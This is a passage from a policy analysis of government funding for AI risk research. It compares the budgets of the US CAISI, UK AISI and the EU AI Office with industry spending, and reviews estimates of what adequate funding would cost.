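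| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Announced in late 2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | None by September 2024 | Founded in 2024 |
| France | National institute for AI evaluation and security | None by September 2024 | Founded in 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | No comparable figure | Founded in 2024 |

Singapore's figure is the least comparable because the government funded the Digital Trust Centre for research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust, and named it the national AI safety institute only two years later. France and Japan placed their institutes within existing organizations, which already had staff and budgets, so the lack of a separate sum doesn't mean they spend nothing.

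The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made an early comparison of this kind in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). It found that the US had announced less for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. Much of the gap came from comparing one or two years of American funding with several years of everyone else's. The group acknowledged this and rated the American budget as "middling at best" on an annual basis. That seems right, since Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than CAISI gets.

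Opponents of mandatory evaluations often say that the methods are too immature to write into law. The institute's job was to improve those methods, but the group doubted it could do so with the money it had. If the group was right, a government can prolong its own reason for waiting to regulate by underfunding the work that would remove that reason, whether or not anyone intends this.

### The EU as a comparison

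The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. If governments that are waiting for evidence before regulating were investing heavily in that evidence, one would expect them to spend more on risk research than the EU does.

UK AISI gets £60 million a year, more than the EU's AI Office, although Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. The European Commission gave no period for the AI Office's €46.5 million, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years, or €9.3 million a year. Adding all of a €9 million tender to a single year brings the total to about €18 million, or roughly £16 million. The AI Office also spends part of its budget on enforcing the law, so its research budget is smaller still.

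The US does not clearly spend more than the EU. CAISI's $10 million a year, or about €9.3 million, is less than the EU's total in a year that includes the tender. AI Forge could put the US ahead if DARPA funds it generously.

The comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The EU also funds AI research through Horizon Europe, its main research program, and work on trustworthy AI is as hard to separate from other AI research there as it is in American budgets. Member states have their own programs, including France's institute. South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, would be a useful second case, but it has no comparable figure.

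The AI Act makes developers pay for evidence. Europe could therefore have plenty of it despite a low public budget, as long as the AI Office has enough experts to spot a weak evaluation. Ten million euros a year doesn't pay for many experts. Britain, by contrast, has more than 100 technical staff but no legal right to see a model.

A government's decision to wait before regulating is a poor guide to how much it spends. Britain and the US both waited, but Britain spends several times as much as the EU on its institute, while the US spends about as much as the EU.

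### Charitable funders

Charities have been important to this field for longer than governments have. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had supported AI safety research for years before NSF started its program. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That is slightly more than the entire Alignment Project, which is worth about $36 million at the October 2026 exchange rate.

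Charities fill some of the gaps. They can approve a grant in weeks, support researchers in any country, and fund work that a government finds politically awkward. They also fund work that officials then build on. NSF's safety program might have been smaller, or not existed at all, without the $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project lists six charities and private funds among its backers.

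Charities can't replace the state where research depends on classified information or unreleased models, however much money they have.

Relying on charities also creates a particular problem for evidence-first policy. A few donors with strong views about AI fund a large part of the field, and opponents of regulation often point this out when they dismiss its findings. The criticism is sometimes unfair, since an experiment can be sound whoever paid for it. But a legislator who distrusts the donors will want someone else, usually a public body, to repeat the work.

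## Public risk research set against industry spending on AI

Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centers and chips for AI. CAISI has $10 million for the year, so the companies would spend up to about $83,000 for every dollar Congress gives the center. This ratio can mislead because it depends heavily on which spending is counted. Including British research money, and comparing the total only with what OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing, lowers it to about $130 for every public dollar.

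The ratio used here is public spending on AI risk research divided by industry spending on AI, for the same year and in US dollars. Fiscal and calendar years can differ by a few months, but this hardly matters when industry spending is thousands of times larger.

### What the industry spends

The largest industry figure is capital expenditure, or company spending on long-lived assets. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' own forecasts for 2026 from their latest results: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta, and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total without SpaceX at $720 billion to $740 billion.

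Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery. If the cloud business gets the same share all year, counting only that share lowers Amazon's figure to about $143 billion and the five-company total to about $751 billion. That total is still too high for AI alone, because cloud companies also rent out computers for ordinary business software, but it leaves out smaller cloud companies and all Chinese ones.

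OpenAI and Anthropic have little capital expenditure because they rent most of their computers. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its capital expenditure in the first half of the year was $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the end of September that spending had reached $18.8 billion, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The companies Anthropic rents from include Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so adding its spending to the $828 billion would count some of the same machines twice.

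OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same accounts.

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is the best source for both developers' spending in a single year. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which put 2025 spending on computing at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, or $23.1 billion together. Roughly half of OpenAI's spending and 60 percent of Anthropic's went to research and development, and the rest went to running models for customers.

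The third figure is private investment, which Stanford HAI puts at $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025. The ratio of CAISI's $10 million to that figure does come to about 1 to 28,600. But the $285.9 billion covers only venture capital and similar investments in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out mergers, stock market listings, government funds and what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend out of their own profits.

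A company's fundraising total can also exceed what it has spent. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time of its filing, according to Tully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company still had most of what it had ever raised. When Anthropic spends the money, much of it will go to cloud companies, which will use it to pay for chips already included in their capital expenditure. The three industry figures therefore overlap and can't be added together.

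### The ratio under each definition

The table compares each of the three industry figures with the three categories of public spending. Category A is the institutes' own budgets, B adds grants for outside risk research, and C adds wider work on trustworthy AI, standards and defense testing. British sums are converted at the October 2026 exchange rate, and the ratios are rounded.

| Public money counted | Sum in 2025 | Sum in 2026 | Against private investment, 2025 | Against OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing, 2025 | Against capital expenditure, 2026 |
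|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, category A | $10 million | $10 million | 1 to 28,600 | 1 to 2,300 | 1 to 83,000 |
| US, category B | $15 million | $38 million | 1 to 19,000 | 1 to 1,500 | 1 to 22,000 |
| US, category C | $56 million | $83 million | 1 to 5,100 | 1 to 410 | 1 to 10,000 |
| US and UK, category A | $103 million | $90 million | 1 to 2,800 | 1 to 220 | 1 to 9,200 |
| US and UK, category B | $142 million | $152 million | 1 to 2,100 | 1 to 160 | 1 to 5,400 |
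| US and UK, category C | $183 million | $197 million | 1 to 1,600 | 1 to 130 | 1 to 4,200 |

Only the category A sums are official budgets. The American figure for category B includes $5 million a year for the National Science Foundation's safety grants, assuming that the $15 million from taxpayers is spread over three years. For 2026 it also includes $22.5 million for DARPA's AI Forge, a generous estimate because the program had no active projects in August. The British figure for category B includes ARIA's Safeguarded AI program and the largest possible public share of the Alignment Project.

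The category C totals are too low for both countries. They include NIST's other AI research but omit spending on defense testing, which may be large, and British work on standards. If the missing programs cost another $1 billion a year, the ratio of category C to capital expenditure would be about 1 to 700. Most of that money would pay for checking that military equipment works, so the higher ratio would be little evidence of more research on severe risks.

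For private investment, the rows for both countries use their combined total of $291.8 billion, of which British AI companies raised only $5.9 billion in 2025. UK AISI's revised budget for 2025-26 was about $93 million, or $1 for every $64 of British private investment. That ratio is about 450 times CAISI's, although UK AISI's budget was only about nine times as large. The rest of the difference comes from the small size of the British industry, so a country's ratio would also improve if its AI companies left.

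### Chips, buildings and tests

Capital expenditure is the most quoted of the three industry figures, but it is the least suitable for judging a research budget because it buys assets that last for years. Fitzgerald reports that Google told investors about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent was for data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. CAISI's $10 million pays mostly for a single year's work.

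A fairer comparison would spread the cost of the equipment over its life. If Google spends $205 billion in those proportions and its data centers last 20 years on average, the 2026 purchases will cost it about $26 billion a year, roughly an eighth of that total. Treating all five companies the same way would raise CAISI's ratio from 1:83,000 to about 1:10,000. This method understates the companies' 2026 costs a little, because they are also using equipment they bought in earlier years.

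A testing body does not need a budget close to that of the companies it tests, because testing a model costs far less than making one. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research computing alone in 2025. That would pay for more than 2,400 evaluations at $3.4 million each, the highest estimate of what one would cost CAISI in FY2027. The number of evaluations needed is certainly much lower, and depends on how many models there are and how many dangers each might pose.

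Industry spending still affects what a public budget can buy. Companies with billions of dollars to spend compete for the same few hundred experts, and they can raise salaries faster than Congress or the Treasury can. If the cost of a good evaluation scientist doubles, a flat budget pays for half as many. Some experiments, such as training several versions of a model to find out what makes it deceive its users, also need a lot of computing power. The prices of researchers and computing time are therefore a better measure of this effect than the $828 billion figure, which is at best a rough sign that both are in demand.

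### Research the ratio leaves out

Frontier developers do a great deal of safety research themselves, so the public figures understate the total effort, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. OpenAI's accounts include safety researchers in the same $19 billion as everyone else who develops its models. Anthropic's expense for computing and infrastructure covers safety experiments, model training and answering customers' questions. Investment data are no more useful, because Stanford HAI's largest category, at $143.2 billion in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

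Even a small share of these budgets would exceed what governments spend. If OpenAI put 1 percent of its 2025 research and development money into safety, it spent $190 million, nearly twice the combined budgets of CAISI and UK AISI. At 5 percent, it spent $950 million. Both percentages are guesses, and the true figure also depends on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count that work as safety research or as product development.

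The companies' public commitments are hard to express as sums of money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project is one of the few exact figures for what a developer has paid toward outside safety research. In 2025 the company spent that much about every two hours.

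Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large developers, and its filing could have shown how much it spends on safety. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought the company was instead "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. That is one reader's interpretation of a document written to attract investors. A company trying to sell shares has reason to make its safety spending look small, and might have reason to make it look large to a legislative committee. Neither account is strong evidence without a standard definition of safety spending and an audited figure.

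A rule requiring developers to report their safety spending would help, though they would have an incentive to define safety broadly. Narrower facts would be easier to verify, such as how many employees work full time on evaluations or how much computing time the company gives to outside testers. A government deciding what to fund would then at least know which subjects the industry already covers well.

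The ratio also leaves out academics who study safety on general research grants. A Georgetown University study gives some idea of how many there were a few years ago. About 2 percent of all AI research was on safety, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5 percent of them, or about 8,600, were on safety. The share among Chinese papers was 1 percent. The number of safety papers worldwide more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

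The researchers used a broad definition of safety that went beyond catastrophic risks, so the share of papers on severe harms must have been smaller than 2 percent. They also had to judge which papers experts would consider highly relevant. The data end around the time ChatGPT came out, before most of today's research on language models and before either institute existed. The 2 percent figure is useful as history, but it doesn't show what researchers publish now.

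It does suggest that category B is too low. If 5 percent of the National Science Foundation's $700 million a year for AI went to safety in Georgetown's broad sense, that would add $35 million and nearly double the American figure for category B in 2026. The ratio to capital expenditure would go from 1:22,000 to about 1:11,000.

In the study, Google and Microsoft were among the largest publishers of safety papers, while OpenAI was not a major contributor to AI research at all. Semafor's reporter thought large technology companies had begun to publish less since ChatGPT made their research commercially valuable. He also argued that lawmakers who care about safety would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive bill, and that it made little sense to propose strict rules without also asking for much more grant money. Few people in government who share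 his view that evidence should come before regulation have offered such funding.

### Growth since 2024

A critic of public funding can accept all these objections to the ratio and still point to its trend. Most of the distortions, such as the long life of a data center, also affected the ratio in 2024, so if it has become much worse since then, something other than the choice of definition must explain the change.

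The gap between public funding for risk research and industry spending on AI has become much wider. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta has nearly tripled in two years, to more than $720 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. CAISI had $10 million in both years, so the ratio of its budget to their spending fell from about 1 to 25,000 to about 1 to 73,000.

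Computing costs at the frontier developers have grown even faster. Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI's bill rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, or 2.8 times as much. Anthropic's bill was 4.3 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. The computing power they paid for has probably grown faster than the bills, because newer chips do more work for the same money.

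| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, FY2024 to FY2026 | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| UK AISI's budget, 2025-26 to 2026-27 | £69 million | £60 million | Down 13 percent |
| Capital expenditure of four companies, 2024 to 2026 | About $250 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion | Nearly 3 times |
| OpenAI's computing costs, 2024 to 2025 | $5.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.8 times |
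| Anthropic's computing costs, first nine months of 2025 and 2026 | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | 4.3 times |

The president's request for $27 million would reverse part of CAISI's decline. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027. The ratio of CAISI's funding to that spending would be about 1 to 37,000, a larger share than in 2026 but a smaller one than in 2024. If CAISI received $10 million again instead, the ratio would be 1 to 100,000.

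Growth rates are more informative than spending levels, but they can also mislead. Much of the new equipment lets more customers use existing models, which creates little extra work for testers. AI can help write and run evaluations, so a fixed number of staff should be able to do more of them each year. A young institution can also grow quickly without becoming large, as UK AISI did when it went from no budget to tens of millions of pounds.

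The center's duties have grown, which is a simpler reason to think that $10 million is not the right budget for both 2024 and 2026. In 2025 it took on evaluations of foreign models, and the White House's AI Action Plan gave it a supporting role in a DARPA-led research program on interpretability, control and robustness. Unless the work has become much cheaper, the center either had too much money in 2024 or has too little now. Kratsios's statement that it would benefit from more money makes the second possibility more likely.

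### Public money for promoting and using AI

Comparing risk research with other public spending on AI avoids most of the problems with the industry figures. A government can't be blamed for spending less than Amazon, but the same ministers or legislators decide how much public money goes to risk research and how much to other AI work.

All public spending on AI is small next to private spending. US federal agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That averages $1.7 billion a year, and the 12-year total is 7 percent of what American AI companies raised in 2025. Part of the gap between CAISI and the industry therefore reflects government's modest role in AI as a whole. CAISI's $10 million would be about 0.6 percent of average annual public spending, which is still low but less extreme than the ratio of 1 to 83,000.

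UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030, more than to any other field. That is £400 million a year, or almost £7 for every £1 in UK AISI's budget. In October, ministers promised the institute an extra £120 million. If it receives all of that money within the same four years, the figure will fall to about £4.40.

The £1.6 billion covers more than promoting AI. One of UKRI's six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI", and the others are skills, infrastructure, economic growth, new technology and the use of AI in research. If UKRI divided the money equally, responsible and trustworthy AI would get about £67 million a year, slightly more than UK AISI receives, but UKRI has not published a division. The strategy also includes up to £250 million for the AI Research Resource, the public computers to which UK AISI has priority access.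 Not all of the money was new, since up to £423 million of the investments UKRI listed when it announced the strategy, for computing and for AI in science, had already been announced.

The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, is a clearer case of promotion. Its £500 million is more than twice the £240 million that UK AISI received for four years in the spending review. The two bodies do different work, and investments in companies may eventually earn the money back, while published evaluations will not. Even so, Britain's spending on risk research is a noticeable fraction of its spending on promoting AI.

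The American imbalance is much larger. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, which will pay for research awards, data sets and facilities. If agencies spend it in one year, that is 500 times CAISI's appropriation. If they spend it evenly over five years, each year's share is 100 times the appropriation. Kovac reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Some of it is probably relabeled research money, since total federal science funding is due to fall in 2027. American spy agencies will also reportedly get $9 billion for AI, but outsiders can't check how much of that is for testing models because most of the intelligence budget is classified.

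It would make no sense to spend equal sums on using AI to discover drugs and on testing models for dangerous abilities. Drug discovery requires laboratories, instruments and clinical data, and its benefits could be enormous, while testing needs mainly skilled people and some computing time. But because testing costs so little, it is hard to blame a flat budget on a shortage of funds. Congress could double CAISI's budget by adding $10 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $5 billion.

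## Estimates of how much public money would be enough

Estimates of the money needed to deal with AI risk run from $26 million a year, for a minimal American testing center, to 1 percent of the US economy, or about $290 billion. They differ so much because the low figures are the cost of a list of tasks, while the high ones are estimates of the most a society should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe. The best estimates of what CAISI needs for its current duties are between about $60 million and $100 million a year, or six to ten times its appropriation.

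### Pricing CAISI's duties

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, made the most detailed estimate in 2026. Its analysts listed the duties that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI, estimated how many people each would take, and multiplied by the cost of employing them. They estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and an equipped one $84 million.

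The limited center could test new models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. It would have no staff to work with DARPA on interpretability and control, and little time for companies or foreign partners. The president's request of $27 million for FY2027 would pay for roughly this version. IFP notes that the White House prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

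The equipped center would carry out every duty on the list. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the regular federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, which comes to about $351,000 per employee. At that rate, the funding for the four workstreams would cover almost exactly 148 people, and the rest of the budget can be calculated from the percentages IFP gives.

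| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 10 people | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 people | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 39 people | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 29 people | $10.2 million |
| Support staff | One for every 6 to 10 others | $5.2 million to $8.7 million |
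| Other overhead | 10 percent of payroll | $5.7 million to $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants | 10 percent of payroll and overhead | $6.3 million to $6.7 million |
| Computing | 8 percent of payroll and overhead | $5.0 million to $5.3 million |
| Total | | $74 million to $79 million |

The total is $5 million to $10 million below $84 million, which IFP describes as an upper figure. To reach $84 million, the center would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four other employees.

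The total depends most on the number of staff and the cost of each one, because everything else is a percentage of payroll. Cutting a fifth of the staff would lower the total by about $15 million. Using the figure of $169,279 per person from NIST's own request would lower it by about $10 million. The 10 percent for overhead probably counts some costs twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already includes running costs. Removing that 10 percent would lower the total by about $7 million.

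Computing is a small part of the budget, but its cost is very uncertain. Five million dollars is probably enough if developers run their own models while CAISI tests them remotely, but it would cover little of the cost if CAISI trained its own models to study how deception arises. Giving CAISI the equivalent of 5 percent of Britain's public supercomputers would add about $15 million to the budget.

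IFP also assumes that an evaluation can last many years before it needs major changes, so CAISI could write its tests first and later move the same people to running them. Recent experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner. On one set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's best score rose from 36 percent in 2023 to 77 percent a year later, above the level of human experts, and to 85 percent in 2025. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish between them. CAISI may therefore need most of its 70 evaluation developers permanently, in addition to the people who run the tests.

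Those scores come from Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Its appendix has a smaller budget for CAISI of $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 employees, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The staff would include ten specialists each in cyberattacks, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, along with 20 general evaluation scientists.

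Egan and colleagues put the cost of an employee at $342,000, close to IFP's figure, so almost all of the difference between the two budgets comes from staff numbers. With IFP's 163 to 173 employees and no other changes, their total would have been $81 million to $84 million. The similar figures are only weak evidence that the cost per employee is right, because both teams started near the top of the same pay scale and added 80 percent. NIST's own request for $16 million to fund 34 new posts is a better check. It works out to about $470,000 per post, including contracts and equipment. The same calculation gives about $500,000 per post for IFP and $592,000 for CNAS.

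Jay Obernolte's tentative $100 million is within reach of IFP's total if CAISI needs more computing than IFP assumed.

The main weakness of this method is that it takes the list of duties as given. About 109 of the 148 people in IFP's four workstreams would develop or run evaluations, write standards or monitor AI, at a cost of roughly $62 million of the $84 million, though some of that work is about competition with China. The rest of the staff would recruit experts, brief officials and represent American interests abroad. The list also leaves out most of what outside grants pay for, such as long-term alignment research and studies of how people use AI. So $84 million is a reasonable price for CAISI as the Trump administration conceives it, but too low for AI risk science as a whole.

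CAISI also could not spend the money well right away. NIST has had trouble filling its existing AI posts, so a center of more than 160 people would take several years to build unless Congress made it much easier to hire at salaries that compete with industry.

The people behind these figures have interests of their own. IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organizations, which might win some of the contracts IFP budgets for. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, paid for the CNAS report, though CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. OpenAI has also called for more funding for the center. The company would benefit from a capable federal tester with no power to regulate, especially if Congress saw the center as an alternative to stricter state laws. But better-funded testers are more likely to find flaws in OpenAI's models, so its support isn't purely self-serving.

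### Matching Britain

IFP also writes that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its center if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI. That figure is much too high if the comparison uses total spending in both countries. UK AISI's £60 million is 0.0043 percent of the roughly £1.4 trillion that the British government spends. Egan and colleagues put CAISI's budget at 0.00014 percent of federal spending, which implies a federal total of about $7 trillion. The matching sum is therefore:

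0.0043 percent × $7 trillion = about $300 million

Scaled by total government spending, UK AISI's original 2025-26 budget of £66 million would be equivalent to $330 million in the United States. IFP's figure of $850 million would require total British spending to be about £540 billion. IFP may have counted all federal spending for the United States but only departmental budgets for Britain, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest. Limiting the American total in the same way, to the roughly $1.8 trillion that Congress appropriates each year, would lower the estimate to about $220 million.

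Other choices raise the estimate. Britain's £1.4 trillion in public spending includes what local councils spend, while the American $7 trillion leaves out what states and cities spend from their own revenue. Adding that would raise the American total to around $11 trillion and the matching sum to about $470 million. If the promised increase takes UK AISI's budget to £100 million a year, matching its share of British public spending would cost the federal government about $500 million.

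A more basic problem with all these figures is that a test doesn't cost more in a larger country. Working out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent takes about the same number of chemists in Washington as in London. Matching Britain's budget in cash makes more sense, and would take about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. This is close to IFP's $84 million, but the two figures are not independent, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks.

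UK AISI's £60 million budget is not clearly based on how much evidence Britain needs, since ministers promised a large increase within months of cutting the budget to that level. If UK AISI has too little money, an American center with the same budget would too. The two governments could share results and divide the work, which would lower the cost to each, although tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons are hard to share even between allies.

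### Taking a share of research spending

In a May 2024 *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in FY2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A third of that is $1.1 billion, 110 times CAISI's appropriation. The same one-third rule implies about £133 million a year for UKRI and more than $6 billion for OpenAI, based on its 2025 research and development spending.

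The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that about 6 percent of the U.S. National Science Foundation's AI funding went to robustness each year and about 2 percent to interpretability. Fairness received another 2 percent, and privacy had grown to about 5 percent. If the same shares applied to the $700 million or more that the foundation now spends on AI each year, robustness and interpretability would get $56 million, compared with $233 million under the one-third rule. Including fairness and privacy would bring the total to $105 million, less than half of what the rule requires.

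A percentage has a clear advantage over a fixed sum because it rises with the spending it is meant to keep up with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same case without giving a number, calling for faster public and private investment in safety research on the grounds that investment in AI capabilities keeps outpacing it. Without such a link, a budget can stay flat, as CAISI's has at $10 million.

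But the rule gives a sum unrelated to any particular task. If Congress had followed the plan behind the Senate roadmap's $32 billion, it would have provided $16 billion for non-defense AI research in FY2025. A third of that would have been $5.3 billion, although the risks would have been much the same. Few researchers are qualified to do the work, so a sudden increase on that scale would partly raise salaries and partly encourage people to relabel existing projects as safety research.

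A funder could also worry that public money would replace private spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) answers that the National Institutes of Health increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. This is encouraging, but the analogy is imperfect because drug companies can patent and sell what they build on public research, while an AI developer gains much less from a published test showing that its model is dangerous.

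The *Science* article has many academic co-authors, who might compete for the grants it recommends. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, later received money from Britain's Alignment Project. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the one-third figure is a judgment that safety deserves an effort comparable to the one that makes AI more powerful, and neither Congress nor the Treasury should treat it as a technical finding.

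### What other safety agencies spend

Americans already pay for agencies that oversee the safety of aircraft, drugs, cars and nuclear reactors. The figures below are approximate budgets for FY2024.

| Agency | Budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nearly $7 billion | Taxes, with almost half from industry fees |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office only | $1.7 billion | Taxes, including those on air travel |
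| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $0.9 billion | Mostly industry fees |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, without grants to states | $0.4 billion | Taxes |

Even the smallest of these budgets is about 40 times CAISI's. The NRC's budget equals about $10 million per commercial power reactor in the country, as much as Congress gives CAISI for all of AI, although the NRC also oversees nuclear fuel, waste and medical isotopes.

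The comparison overstates CAISI's underfunding because these agencies have duties that CAISI lacks. They write binding rules, license products or people, inspect factories and investigate failures, and some deal with thousands of companies. CAISI tests a few dozen models at most and has no power to stop a release. A budget of $1 billion might suit an AI licensing agency, but a government still deciding whether it wants one needs far less.

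The agencies' budgets also leave out most of the cost of the evidence. Drug companies run and pay for the clinical trials that FDA staff review. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the highway agency buys a sample to check. If the law required AI developers to run specified tests, CAISI could spend its money on checking those tests, and a budget of $60 million to $100 million would pay for a lot of checking.

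Fees would be another way to make developers pay. Congress first let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews in 1992, when long delays were frustrating the companies. In FY2025 the fee for an application that included clinical data was $4.3 million. About 20 such fees a year would cover the $84 million for IFP's equipped center. If five developers split that amount equally, each would pay about $17 million, roughly 0.05 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

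Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. The FDA renegotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years, and the agreements include deadlines for reviews. Critics argue that this arrangement encourages the agency to favor speed over caution. Congress could reduce the problem by setting AI fees in law and basing them on a company's size or computing power, so a developer could not save money by avoiding the center or punish the center for a bad result.

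CAISI could not just start charging for its tests, because they are voluntary and developers could refuse them. Collecting fees dependably would require a law that makes developers pay and probably also makes them submit their models. Under a strict evidence-first policy, the government would delay such a law until it had the evidence the fees were meant to fund, so taxpayers would have to fund the research in the meantime.

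IFP supports a voluntary alternative, the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to accept money from companies and charities. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects that are awkward to run through the federal budget, but it would be a poor way to pay for tests of the donors' own models. IFP accepts that the center's core work would still need appropriations.

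### Weighing costs against benefits

In *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, researchers at the policy research organization RAND used break-even analysis to examine whether a large national investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks (2026), a website for public debate. An analyst using this method starts with a program's cost and calculates how much harm the program would have to prevent to be worth the money. The analyst can then ask whether preventing that much harm is believable without first having to agree with others on the probability of a disaster.

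IFP's equipped center makes a convenient example. If an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the center would break even by reducing the chance of one in any given year by:

$84 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0084 percent

That is about 1 in 12,000. For an accident costing $1 billion, the center would have to prevent one every 12 years. A case for funding based on these smaller accidents doesn't depend on contested forecasts about superintelligence. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal cost of using the technology, with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more. On this view, a country that manages the risks well could end up ahead of one that adopts AI faster, because it keeps more of the benefits.

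The size of the possible losses is uncertain, but governments have dealt with this problem before. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still have to guess at events with no precedent, but their guesses would be explicit, and Congress could compare them with the cost of prevention.

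The highest estimates come from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they write safety regulations (Stanford GSB, 2026). Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $86,000. Spreading that amount over 20 years justifies spending roughly 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) each year, if the spending works. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) modeled the problem under a range of assumptions and found that in most cases spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

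One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, or nearly 3,500 times the cost of IFP's equipped center. The figure seems less extreme when compared with the response to Covid-19. In a March 2025 draft, Jones estimated that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Jones's argument supports taking the risk seriously, but it is a poor guide to a research budget. His figure covers all spending to reduce the risk, not just research, and it depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. The first $100 million might pay for tests that change how every developer releases its models, while the last $100 billion might achieve nothing because there are too few people and good ideas to fund. Economists struggle to estimate the returns on research even in established fields. The Federation of American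 Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) reports that estimates of the return on federal research, which costs nearly $150 billion a year, vary wildly with the method and data.

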